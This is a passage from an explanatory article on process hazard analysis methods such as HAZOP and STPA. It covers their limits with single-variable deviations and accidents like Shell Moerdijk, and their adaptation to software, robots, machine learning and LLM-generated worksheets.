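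Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something wrong. As the heater became more complicated, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inlet valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although incoming cold water lowers it. Diemert and Weber found that even faulty explanations sometimes led them to useful ideas. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023.

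Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets repeat many stock phrases, which may be why a model could imitate the wording without describing something that could happen in the plant.

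A team using these models would have had to read three to five scenarios to find a valid one. That might be worthwhile if the valid one was new to the team, but the share of valid scenarios does not measure how many of the plant's hazards a model found. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 of those would have been valid.

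The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards. This is a particular weakness when setting limits, because an instruction to inspect a valve regularly, unlike an alarm or a trip, has no set point.

Better prompts reduce invented scenarios but do not eliminate them. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes a week-long trial of an application called HAZOP.AI. The developers greatly improved the results by refining the instructions, but the output still included some failures that could not credibly happen and conclusions that the available information did not support. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried several prompting techniques on a deployable water production system. System experts reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy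 and usefulness, and the paper presents the models as support for the early stages of a study.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. These newer models often described a hazard plausibly but left out critical details of the driving situation. They were worse at rating the risk. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 means perfect classification. A major source of error was misjudging whether people could still control the situation. Car makers use a different procedure from HAZOP, but a HAZOP team has to make similar judgments about whether an operator could respond in time.

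Large language models can now produce HAZOP worksheets quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 rows in 20 minutes. They relied on expert opinion to judge the rows because few industrial HAZOPs are available as a reference.

### An ammonia plant designed by agents

In the most ambitious example, Schweidtmann (2026, *ChemE-as-Code*) had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 design an ammonia plant from a written brief. The agents also carried out the HAZOP, which cost $11.83, including reviews by other agents.

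In one of their scenarios, a furnace heats tubes full of process gas. If the temperature controller reads too low, the furnace burns too much fuel and the tubes may rupture. The agents listed the controller's own high-temperature alarm but, as a good human team would have done, gave it no credit as a safeguard because it was part of the failed control loop. They recommended an independent trip.

Nobody knows what share of the plant's hazards the agents found, because no HAZOP team has reviewed their work. The reviewing agents caught some serious omissions in the overall design. For example, several heat exchangers had a large pressure difference between their two sides, and the designers had not considered what would happen if a tube broke. But the reviewers used the same model as the designers, and Schweidtmann does not count them as independent. If two sessions of one model agree, both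 may have missed the same things, as all eight teams overlooked temperature.

Schweidtmann also measured how well conventional programs check the finished design. The programs apply 466 fixed rules, such as one that forbids a trip from sharing a sensor with the control loop it protects against. They caught all 19 errors the testers planted with the rules in mind. A separate agent that could not see the rules then planted 12 more, and the programs correctly identified only four.

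One error the programs failed to identify was a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, the kind of conflict that Klein and Thompson tell auditors to look for. The programs reported only that something had changed. They reported nothing when the agent altered a pressure-reducing valve to fail open instead of closed. That change adds a new cause of "more pressure" downstream, and the programs had no rule for it.

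## Accidents that limits on single variables do not prevent

A HAZOP team could find every deviation in a plant and still miss an accident that needs two of them at once. Ten parameters and seven guide words give 70 deviations for a node. Choosing two different parameters and a guide word for each gives 45 × 49, or 2,205, pairs. Primatech estimates that a node of medium complexity takes two to four hours. If a team spent four hours on the 70 deviations, the pairs would take another 126 hours at the same pace. Many pairs would make no sense, but the team would still have to look at them to find that out. Teams therefore mostly study deviations one at a time.

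Considering deviations one at a time also makes sense because unrelated deviations rarely coincide. Suppose two deviations each happen once in ten years and last a day. They would overlap about once in 18,000 years, less often than the liquefied gas plant's target of one fatal accident in 10,000 years. But if one goes unnoticed for a year each time, they would overlap about once a century. At Torrance, the valve had been eroding for six years when the steam pressure became too low. The argument also fails when one event causes both deviations, as when a power cut stops a reactor's cooling pump and stirrer. A team short of time could therefore concentrate on pairs that share a cause and on deviations that can stay hidden.

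Because the two causes may also lie in different parts of the plant, Primatech recommends adding a "global node" that represents the whole process.

### When one limit depends on another

Separate limits can mislead even if each is correct. In an invented example, a reactor is safe as long as T + 2c is at most 190, where T is the temperature in °C and c is the percentage of a reactive ingredient. The reactor normally runs at 130°C with 20% of the ingredient.

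For example, a reactor might be safe only while T + 2c is at most 190, where T is the temperature in °C and c is the concentration in percent. It normally runs at 130°C and 20%. A team studying "more temperature" would assume the normal concentration and find that the reactor is safe up to 150°C. Studying "more concentration" at the normal temperature, it would find that the reactor is safe up to 30%. But if the plant adopts 150°C and 30% as its limits, it allows both at once, and T + 2c can reach 210, which is above the safe maximum of 190.

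| Limits | Highest T + 2c they allow | Do they allow 150°C at 20%, which is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C and 30% | 210 (unsafe) | Yes |
| 130°C and 30% | 190 | No |
| 140°C and 25% | 190 | No |
| T + 2c at most 190 | 190 | Yes |

Lowering the temperature limit to 130°C makes the reactor safe but leaves no room above its normal temperature. Limits of 140°C and 25% concentration leave some room for both but rule out some safe combinations. On a graph of temperature against concentration, the safe region is a triangle, while two fixed limits form a rectangle. If the reactor never runs below 100°C, the largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle covers half of it. With a third variable that trades off in the same way, the largest box would cover only 22% of the safe region.

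A joint limit avoids this waste. The control system could calculate T + 2c continuously, or the operating procedure could list a maximum temperature for each concentration: 170°C at 10%, 150°C at 20% and 130°C at 30%. Both methods require reliable measurements of temperature and concentration, and tests of the reaction to establish the formula.

Pasman and Rogers describe a real process with a similar problem in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*. A reactor destroyed toxic residue from the production of the pesticide methomyl by heating the residue in a solvent to 135°C. If the reactor cooled below 130°C, the incoming residue broke down more slowly and built up. Reheating the reactor to its normal temperature could then start a runaway reaction. A limit on high temperature would not prevent this, because 135°C is the normal operating temperature. Before reheating, operators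 would need to measure the concentration of residue and adjust the heating to it.

Paul Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP, which Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarizes, lists "multiple, compound and repeated deviations" among the method's weaknesses. Others include the way deviations spread through a plant and the difficulty of identifying every aspect of the design intent. The critique also mentions reactive chemicals and changes to the process. Teams that know the weaknesses can partly compensate for them. The critique also lists the method's focus on deviations, which is the subject of a more basic objection.

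### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that older methods rest on an incomplete idea of how accidents happen. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The older methods assume that accidents come from component failures, including human errors, or from deviations in operating conditions that lead to such failures.
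2. Accidents also happen when every component works as designed, because the components interact in a way nobody foresaw. Software, for example, does not wear out. It usually contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation they misunderstood or overlooked.
3. A method that looks for departures from a design uses that design as its standard, so it can overlook mistakes in the design itself.
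4. These methods therefore miss some accidents. They will miss more as plants rely more on software, and as operators spend their time supervising automatic systems instead of controlling equipment directly.

A defender of HAZOP would dispute the third step, which Leveson leaves mostly implicit. A HAZOP team can find a design mistake if the mistake lets some quantity leave its intended range. In the New South Wales kerosene example, considering the deviation "high level" led the team to notice that the column had no safeguard against flooding. A deviation also doesn't require a broken component. At the Kansas plant, the truck's pump and hose worked properly but delivered the acid to the wrong tank. Leveson acknowledges that HAZOP is very powerful and looks at more than failures. The argument is therefore stronger against methods that consider only failures.

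Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines have to keep a system within constraints. One example is an ordinary process limit, a pressure that a reactor must never exceed. Other constraints apply to design, management and daily operations. Pasman and Rogers describe the constraints as combinations of values that mark the edge of the safe state, which would also cover the joint limit on temperature and concentration.

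### How STPA works

STPA has four steps, shown here for the British fuel tank:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people responsible for the system decide what they want to prevent and which states could lead to it. For the tank, the loss could be deaths in a fire, and the hazard a fuel level above 19.5 meters.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the process, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. The diagram can include managers and regulators as well as operators and software.
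3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when giving it, or failing to give it, could lead to a hazard.
4. **Scenarios.** They then look for reasons why this might happen. If the level gauge stuck at 18 meters, for instance, an operator would think that the tank still had room and let the delivery continue.

Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, lists four types of unsafe control action. The examples below apply them to the command that closes the tank's inlet valve:

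| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The level passes 19.42 m and the trip does nothing |
| The command itself creates a hazard | The valve closes while a ship is still pumping, and the pressure in the pipe surges |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The trip acts at 19.49 m, too late to stop the fuel |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve stops moving when it is half closed |

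Pasman and Rogers call these four prompts guide words, and they overlap with HAZOP's "no" and the "early" and "late" that some practitioners add. The main difference is that STPA analysts apply the prompts to control actions, such as the trip, while a HAZOP team applies its guide words to process variables, such as level. A HAZOP team might list the trip as a safeguard against "more level" and discover the pressure surge only when it studied the filling line. Analysts using the STPA prompts ask directly whether a working trip could do harm.

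Each unsafe action becomes a constraint, such as "the trip must stop the flow before the fuel reaches 19.5 meters". As with a HAZOP, engineers must calculate the trip setting separately.

Analysts can start STPA earlier than a HAZOP, before a detailed design exists. Pasman and Rogers find that it works well when analysts start at the top of an organization and work down, but that those who start from individual components easily get lost in the details. Engineers use it widely in aviation, defense and car making, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends it to advanced AI.

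### The fertilizer plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most useful comparison of the two methods. The study examined the part of a fertilizer plant that removes carbon dioxide from process gas. Before the plant started up, a team led by facilitators with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, controls and procedures.

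The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was a valve supplying seal gas, which stops process gas from leaking out of machinery. The valve should have closed whenever the methanator, a reactor, tripped, but the HAZOP had not identified this requirement.

A separate team that did not know about the fire then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant started up. Leveson reports that this team anticipated the fire's causes and the corrections the plant made afterwards, with less than half the people and time the HAZOP team used. The STPA team also knew less about the plant, although its members could ask questions about it.

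Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as blocked valves. The HAZOP gave too little attention to missing control logic, missing feedback and conflicts between controllers. For example, one event might trigger an automatic trip and prompt an operator to open a valve that counteracts it. Another gap was an automatic trip that works in all but one situation, so operators may come to rely on it.

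This is good evidence that STPA can find a hazard that a competent HAZOP team missed. It is much weaker evidence about which method finds more hazards:

- The researchers used a plant where an accident had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP. On that accident, STPA could do better than HAZOP or equally badly, but HAZOP could not do better than STPA.
- Leveson gives no count of the hazards that only the HAZOP found. With 436 actions, there may have been some.
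- The study covers one system and one team for each method. Results also varied between HAZOP teams in the separator study, so some of the difference may come from the people.
- Leveson developed STPA and has an interest in the result, though the same article calls for more comparisons, including of cost.

Earlier comparisons may have been unfair to STPA, because they often used simple systems and compared experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. More studies would not settle the matter without an agreed way to score the methods. Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues, in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, report that effective measures are not yet readily available. They propose one that calculates how much interactions between people, equipment and procedures contribute to a scenario. This measure would give higher scores to methods that find the kind of accident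 Leveson describes, but would not show how many hazards they missed.

### Shell Moerdijk

On June 3, 2014, two explosions at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, injured two workers and threw debris up to 800 meters. Leveson's analysis found that none of the physical controls failed until the reactor burst, so the accident is a useful test of whether a search for deviations would miss accidents of this kind.

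The Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) describes the explosions at Shell's Moerdijk plant. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in two reactors and were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. A stream of nitrogen was supposed to help spread the liquid over the pellets. Shell believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, because a 1977 test had shown no reaction. But the company had since changed catalysts, and ethylbenzene began to react with the new one at about 90°C. The liquid carried heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry ones kept getting hotter, and at about 180°C a further reaction began to produce gas.

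Whether a temperature was dangerous therefore depended on how well the liquid covered the pellets, much as it depended on concentration in the invented reactor. A limit on temperature alone would also have been hard to enforce, because the reactors had too few sensors to detect the hot spots.

Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, describes a reactor explosion. At 22:16, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic valve closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the operator did not reset the valve when the level returned to normal. The pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45, then very quickly. An alarm sounded at 12 bar, 23 seconds before the reactor exploded. The relief valves could not release the gas fast enough.

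The closed valve supports Leveson's point about interactions. High liquid level required closing the line, while high pressure required keeping it open. Each response was reasonable for its own limit, but closing the line to protect against high level made the high pressure worse.

The accident does not show that deviations were absent, though. There were several, some of them more than two hours before the explosion:

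| Quantity | Intended or normal value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen flow | 475 kg an hour in the design | 240 kg an hour |
| Ethylbenzene flow in the second reactor | About 22 tonnes an hour | Almost zero twice in the last hour |
| Pressure difference across the catalyst in the second reactor | 20 to 50 millibar | 100 to 200 millibar between 20:30 and 22:05 |
| Liquid level in the second separation vessel | Below the level that closes the gas line | Above it at 22:16 |

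"Less flow" and "more level" are among the first deviations a HAZOP team considers. The operators at the Shell plant saw alarms, but they expected unstable readings at this stage of the start-up. Neither the control room operator nor the shift's team leader had started the unit after a catalyst change before, because these changes happen only every three or four years. Shell's rules required operators to stabilize, slow or stop a process that left its limits, but allowed exceptions during start-up if no danger could arise. Shell had set limits for start-up when it designed the plant, but staff omitted or miscopied some of them in the work instructions. The Safety Board concluded that the operators had several reasons to stop the process and could have done so. Ordinary limits on single variables might therefore have prevented this accident if the operators had known them and acted on them.

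The nitrogen flow also gives some support to Leveson. After the explosion, Shell calculated that spreading the liquid properly required about 1,700 kg an hour, more than three times the design value of 475 kg. If the operators had kept the flow at the design value, it would not have deviated, but some pellets would probably still have been dry. Studying deviations from the design value would have given a team no reason to question it.

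Shell assessed the Moerdijk unit in 1997 with a Desk Safety Review rather than a HAZOP, so the accident is not an example of a failed HAZOP. The review covered normal production and the step just before it, in which hydrogen prepares the catalyst. Shell left out the warming step because it considered that step harmless, and a HAZOP that left it out would have missed the accident too.

Including the warming step might not have been enough. A team that believed ethylbenzene was inert could have written "less nitrogen flow" on the worksheet and found no serious consequence. It could also have applied "no flow" to the gas line and decided the relief valves were adequate. An STPA team that asked when closing the line could be unsafe might have reached the same conclusion. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, reports that one lesson a Shell safety engineer drew was to let outsiders help review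 the experimental program.

### Would a fuller design intent have been enough?

A defender of HAZOP can reply that the guide words were adequate but the design was inadequately described. Primatech takes this view of missed scenarios in general. If the design intent at Moerdijk had included "all the pellets stay wet during warming" and "gas can always leave the reactor", the guide words "part of" and "no" would have produced the right deviations.

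The reply is convincing for the pellets. Shell already knew that dry patches could cause a runaway reaction in the later steps, so its staff could have written the same requirement for the warming step without discovering anything new. The reply is less convincing for the fertilizer plant, where the missing requirement was "the seal gas valve closes when the methanator trips", because anyone able to write that had already found the problem. The reply is also hard to disprove, since after any accident someone can add the missing requirement and say that a guide word would have covered it.

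The reply is useful before an accident only if a team can find such requirements without knowing the hazard. For every trip, a team could ask what each connected valve should do when the trip acts. Ten trips and 20 valves would give 200 questions, which is tedious but possible. STPA's diagram of controllers and commands serves the same purpose. HAZOP can also cover commands, since Primatech allows a control loop to be a node. A team could then apply "no" or "late" to a command as easily as to a flow.

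In practice, STPA makes these questions part of the procedure, while HAZOP relies on the team to think of them. At the fertilizer plant, an experienced HAZOP team and its reviewers did not ask the question that mattered. At Moerdijk, as at T2, answering better questions would still have required measurements. Shell worked out that the reaction starts at 90°C, and the figure of 1,700 kg of nitrogen an hour, only after the explosion.

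## Guide words applied to software, robots and machine learning

Engineers have also used guide words on computer systems. The method changes least when the signals represent physical quantities. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the standard guide words to the controls of a dam's spillway gates, which release water from the reservoir. The parameters are sensor readings, control signals and the response of the gate's motor. A gate can open too far, so "more" keeps its usual meaning and engineers can still set a limit on the gate's position.

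Other adaptations apply guide words to a message, a training label or a user's expectations. Deviations in these may have no scale on which to set a limit.

### Messages that are missing, early or wrong

In the 1990s, McDermid and Pumfrey of the University of York adapted HAZOP for software as Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). The node is a flow of information, for example from a sensor to a program or from a program to a motor. The parameter is the service the flow delivers, and SHARD uses only five guide words.

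In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reinterpreted the five guide words for robots. Their robot, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold patients in place because of the radiation.

| Guide word | Meaning for software | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
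| Omission | The service never arrives | The robot misses a request for help |
| Commission | A service arrives when it is not required | The robot moves without a command |
| Early | The service arrives too soon | The robot responds before a task condition is met |
| Late | The service arrives too late | The robot responds slowly to a request for help |
| Value | The data are wrong | The robot uses too much force |

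"Value" combines "more", "less" and "other than", so it no longer indicates whether to look for a maximum or a minimum. "Early" and "late" can lead to a numerical limit if the service has a deadline. If the service only has to come after another event, they lead to an interlock instead.

Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe actions arising from how people use the robot. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, without any component failing. They derived safety requirements from these hazards. The robot's design already includes several interlocks, which prevent it from moving and the X-ray from firing until the system has verified the patient's posture and its own readiness and the radiographer has approved.

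Each of these conditions is either met or not met. The team also needed to know how much weight the arms had to carry. They tested this with a 50 kg mannequin fitted with force sensors and found that it was 8 to 14 kg, depending on the patient's weight and the support needed.

### Robots described by diagrams

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes its nodes from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. A node can be a task, a message between a person and the robot, or a diagram of the robot's operating modes. For a task, the parameters are the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. For a message, they include its order, timing, recipient and contents. The guide words are mostly the standard ones, with additions such as "early" and "late".

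One of the robots is a motorized walker that helps frail patients stand up. Applying six guide words to each of the task's nine conditions gives 54 deviations. For example, one condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. With the guide word "no", the deviation is that the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall.

Another condition is that the battery has enough charge for the robot to lift the patient and later help them sit down. Otherwise, the robot may stop partway. The worksheet recommends working out the highest possible power consumption in advance and using the low end of the battery estimate. That would give a minimum charge once someone had measured the consumption. A recommendation about the robot's height similarly calls for safety margins at the top and bottom of the range without specifying their size.

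Guiochet mentions a numerical limit, a maximum speed of 20 centimeters a second, as an example of a condition that designers set before the analysis. The analyst then asks what would happen if the robot failed to check its speed or wrongly concluded that it was slow enough. Sutton recommends the same order for process plants, with the limit as an input to the study.

Three research projects tried the method. The figures below combine the deviations for tasks and messages.

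| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations given a concrete meaning | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Walker | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Second factory robot | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Guiochet describes the three projects as almost equally complex, but the analysts gave a concrete meaning to 45% of the deviations in the first and 6% in the third. Each project had a different analyst, which may explain much of the gap. The third project also found the most hazards, so a long worksheet is not a sign of a better study. Each study took one person less than half a month.

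For the walker, the method found every hazard that an earlier workshop of safety and robotics experts had found, and ten more, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The method therefore improved on the workshop, but this comparison doesn't measure what share of the walker's hazards it found. Guiochet also points out that the diagrams leave out the robot's surroundings. The same task might go differently in poor light, for example.

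### Difficult images

Light is central to CV-HAZOP, which adapts HAZOP to computer vision, the software that interprets camera images. The Austrian research institute AIT, which developed the method, divides the vision system into "locations", which serve as nodes, and defines parameters for each (AIT, 2014). If a lamp were a location and its brightness a parameter, the guide word "more" would suggest glare.

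*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, describes a HAZOP analysis meant to decide which situations a set of test images should cover. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine vision experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced more than 900 entries. The dissertation *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that the list later grew to more than 1,000.

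Unlike most HAZOP teams, Zendel and colleagues could check whether the hazards on their list caused trouble. They marked the hazards in two public collections of stereo images, pairs of pictures from which a program works out distances. They report that six programs performed worse at the marked hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) extended the comparison to five collections and nine programs, and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. These results support the entries on the list but cannot show how many hazards are missing from it.

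CV-HAZOP produces a number, the share of listed hazards that a collection of test images covers. This number measures the quality of the test but does not set an operating limit for the vision system. For example, the entry for glare would not include the brightness at which a program starts to miss obstacles. Researchers could find that brightness by testing the program on progressively brighter images.

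### From the vehicle to the layers of its model

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) examined the machine learning itself in more detail in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. HILLS has three levels. The nodes at the first level are parts of the whole system, such as the flow of data from the camera. At the second level, they are steps in developing the model, such as collecting and labeling images, and at the third, they are groups of layers inside the model.

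The method keeps "no" and "part of", while "more" and "less" now refer to amounts of data. It adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (some of the data cannot be labeled) and "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data). Here is one row from each level, slightly simplified:

| Level | Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action, because no data reach the classifier | The vehicle follows an erratic path | The camera briefly sends nothing | Keep a "maximum safe distance" when uncertain |
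| Development | Wrong label | The model is inaccurate | People mislabel images | Keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features | The model loses information from the image | A poor setting in a layer that condenses the image | Choose a more suitable type of layer |

The first two mitigations need numbers, but the worksheet gives no distance and leaves the reliability as X. The New South Wales refinery worksheet similarly included a request for a high-level alarm without giving its height.

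An invented example shows what it would take to replace X. Suppose the vehicle approaches 100 obstacles a year. A separate sonar prevents a collision in nine out of ten cases where the classifier misses the obstacle, and the owner accepts one collision in ten years. The highest acceptable error rate is then:

100 × error rate × 0.1 = 0.1 collisions a year, so the error rate is 0.01

X would be 99%. The guide words led to the question, but the number of obstacles, the sonar's performance and the acceptable risk came from elsewhere. The owner would also have to test the classifier in realistic conditions, since a model that is right 99% of the time in clear water may do much worse in murky water.

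Qi and colleagues suggest connecting the three levels with a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how the probability of one event depends on others. The probabilities in their example are only illustrative. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) instead pairs HAZOP with fault tree analysis, a quantitative method that works out how component failures combine to cause a system failure.

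### An automated vehicle in a factory

*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that HAZOP would need to be modified because the standard had no guide words for an automated vehicle's specific tasks.

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes new guide words. Chambers works in the Science Division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but the proposal is not official policy. The paper's example is a small flatbed vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. The vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An AI system makes all the steering and speed decisions, and the vehicle has no wires or tape on the floor to guide it.

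The worksheet has five rows, each with its own guide word. Two of them run as follows, in plainer words:

| | Row for navigation | Row for route planning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Sensor input | The model's confidence |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation | Overconfidence |
| Deviation | The vehicle takes a shiny floor for open space | The vehicle is too sure it will clear an obstacle and tries a risky maneuver |
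| Causes | Glare; sensors drifting out of calibration | Poor checks of the confidence scores; no measure of uncertainty |
| Consequences | It hits a person or a structure; production stops | It hits a person or equipment; goods are damaged; the system locks up |
| Safeguards | Remote override by a person; emergency stop buttons | Human supervision; software that confines the vehicle to permitted zones |
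| Recommendations | Check sensor data as they arrive; test in more varied conditions | Make the confidence scores explainable; include uncertainty in route planning |

The other guide words are "bias amplification", where the vehicle is bad at detecting certain objects, such as dark ones; "drift", where its performance gets worse over time, perhaps because the factory has changed; and "generalisation failure", where it doesn't respond properly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles.

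The standard guide words could cover most of these additions, as they could earlier ones. "Overconfidence" is "more" confidence, and "misinterpretation" is "other than" applied to what the vehicle perceives. The added words are still useful as prompts, but they describe known AI failures, and some are closer to causes than to deviations. Chambers lists "concept drift", a change in the patterns the model learned, among the causes of the deviation under "drift". A team that used only the added words would be less likely to find a new kind of failure, so it should keep the standard ones too.

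None of the five rows contains a numerical limit. One safeguard against poor detection of dark objects is a reduced-speed zone, but the worksheet doesn't give the speed.

Engineers could calculate the speed limit once they had measured the distance at which the vehicle reliably detects people. In an invented example, the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 meter per second every second. At 2 meters a second, it travels 1 meter before braking and 2 meters while braking, so it needs 3 meters to stop. At 1 meter a second, it needs only 1 meter. If it reliably detects people 3 meters away, its speed limit could be 2 meters a second, before any safety margin. If tests of the row on dark objects showed that it detects people in dark clothing only at 1 meter, the limit would have to be halved to 1 meter a second, much as the stuck valve lowered the reactor's trip setting.

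### Are the vehicle's safeguards independent?

Chambers does give numbers in a LOPA worksheet for two types of collision. All the figures for safeguards are probabilities of failure when needed.

| | The AI drifts and the vehicle hits an object | A person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the cause | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| First safeguard | The AI system's own anomaly detection: 0.1 | The same: 0.1 |
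| Second safeguard | Remote override by an operator: 0.1 | Conventional laser scanners that force a stop: 0.01 |
| Third safeguard | Separate lidar system to avoid collisions: 0.01 | The same: 0.01 |
| Fourth safeguard | Emergency stop button: 0.1 | Fences: 0.1 |
| **Resulting frequency** | **0.000001 a year** | **0.0000001 a year** |
| Target | 0.00001 a year | 0.000001 a year |

Both results are ten times better than their targets, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers doubts that the anomaly detection is independent, because it could fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. Without that safeguard, both results only equal their targets.

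For the first collision, Chambers also counts the emergency stop button as independent because its hardware is separate from the AI software. But the button and the remote override both rely on a person noticing the danger, and if it is the same person, only one of them should count. Removing the anomaly detection and one of these two safeguards raises the frequency to 0.0001 a year, ten times the target.

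The person would also need time to act. The vehicle in the invented example, moving at 2 meters a second, would cover the last 3 meters in 1.5 seconds, but the operator of the British fuel tank has five minutes. Human safeguards are more useful against slow deterioration that someone can notice before the vehicle approaches anything.

The constant rate for drift is also questionable because, while a pump may fail about once in ten years, a drifting model can become more dangerous every week until someone corrects it. Chambers warns that reassessing the risks at fixed intervals, or only after certain events, may miss such changes.

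Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, also argues that analysts should treat AI failures as dependent on other failures. One remedy the paper describes is to have a simpler, rule-based system run alongside the AI and take over when the risk rises. The laser scanners in the second collision play a similar role.

Chambers also ranks failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Misreading the surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, while a deliberate attack on the sensors scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. These scores help a company decide what to fix first, but they do not set limits on how fast the vehicle may go or how close it may come to a person.

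### Departures from what users expect

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, use guide words to look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy. One version of their family of methods, X-HAZOP, applies guide words to fiction, where "not enough" plot means that too little happens in a story.

The version for ethical hazards uses a robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy as its nodes, and replaces design intent with the user's expectations. "More", for instance, means the robot does more of something than the user expects. A team can therefore find a hazard in a robot that works exactly as its designers intended, which answers part of Leveson's objection to using the design as the standard. However, users may expect different things, so they may disagree about whether a behavior is a deviation.

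Five people tried the method on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. Using the guide word "more", they identified hazards including loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. Using "opposite", they identified deception and loss of trust. At least two of the hazards, including erosion of confidence, do not usually appear in published lists. The group did not have time to go through all the combinations. They found the discussion after the guide words the most useful part.

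The results included hazards but no limits. A limit on addiction, for example, would require a measure, such as hours of use a day, and evidence about when use becomes harmful.

### Guide words and limits for AI in nuclear plants

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, is more useful on limits. It also recommends using guide words at two levels. A team would apply ordinary words such as "more", "less" and "other" to components and data flows. For the wider system, including its users, the team would use guide words based on known AI "pathologies", meaning unwanted behaviors such as hallucination. It might ask, for instance, whether operators could come to trust the AI too much. Adelard lists developing these guide words as future research.

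The simplest limit it describes is a cap. Conventional software can cut off an AI system's output at a maximum value, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far. The AI's mistakes are then safe, provided every combination of permitted values is safe. The invented reactor's separate limits of 150°C and 30% don't meet this condition. Adelard adds that a safe cap is not enough to justify using AI, because a random number generator behind the same cap would be safe too.

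For more complicated tasks, Adelard distinguishes three regions:

- The **operational envelope** covers the conditions in which the system is expected to work.
- The **safe region** covers the conditions in which it remains safe, and comes from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
- The **effective region** covers the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests indicate that it works well.

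The operational envelope should lie inside both the safe and the effective regions, and a monitor should intervene when the system leaves either one. Similarly, the fuel tank's normal window lies below its safe operating limit. The boundaries are harder to draw for an AI system, because its inputs may have many dimensions and it can fail on an isolated case well inside the region where it was tested.

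Tighter limits on the monitor make the system easier to check, but they may also remove the benefit of using AI.

### STPA applied to AI

Researchers have also adapted STPA, which needed fewer changes because it already analyzed commands and decisions. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on a model that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, a program that controls an insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They used what they learned to write PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

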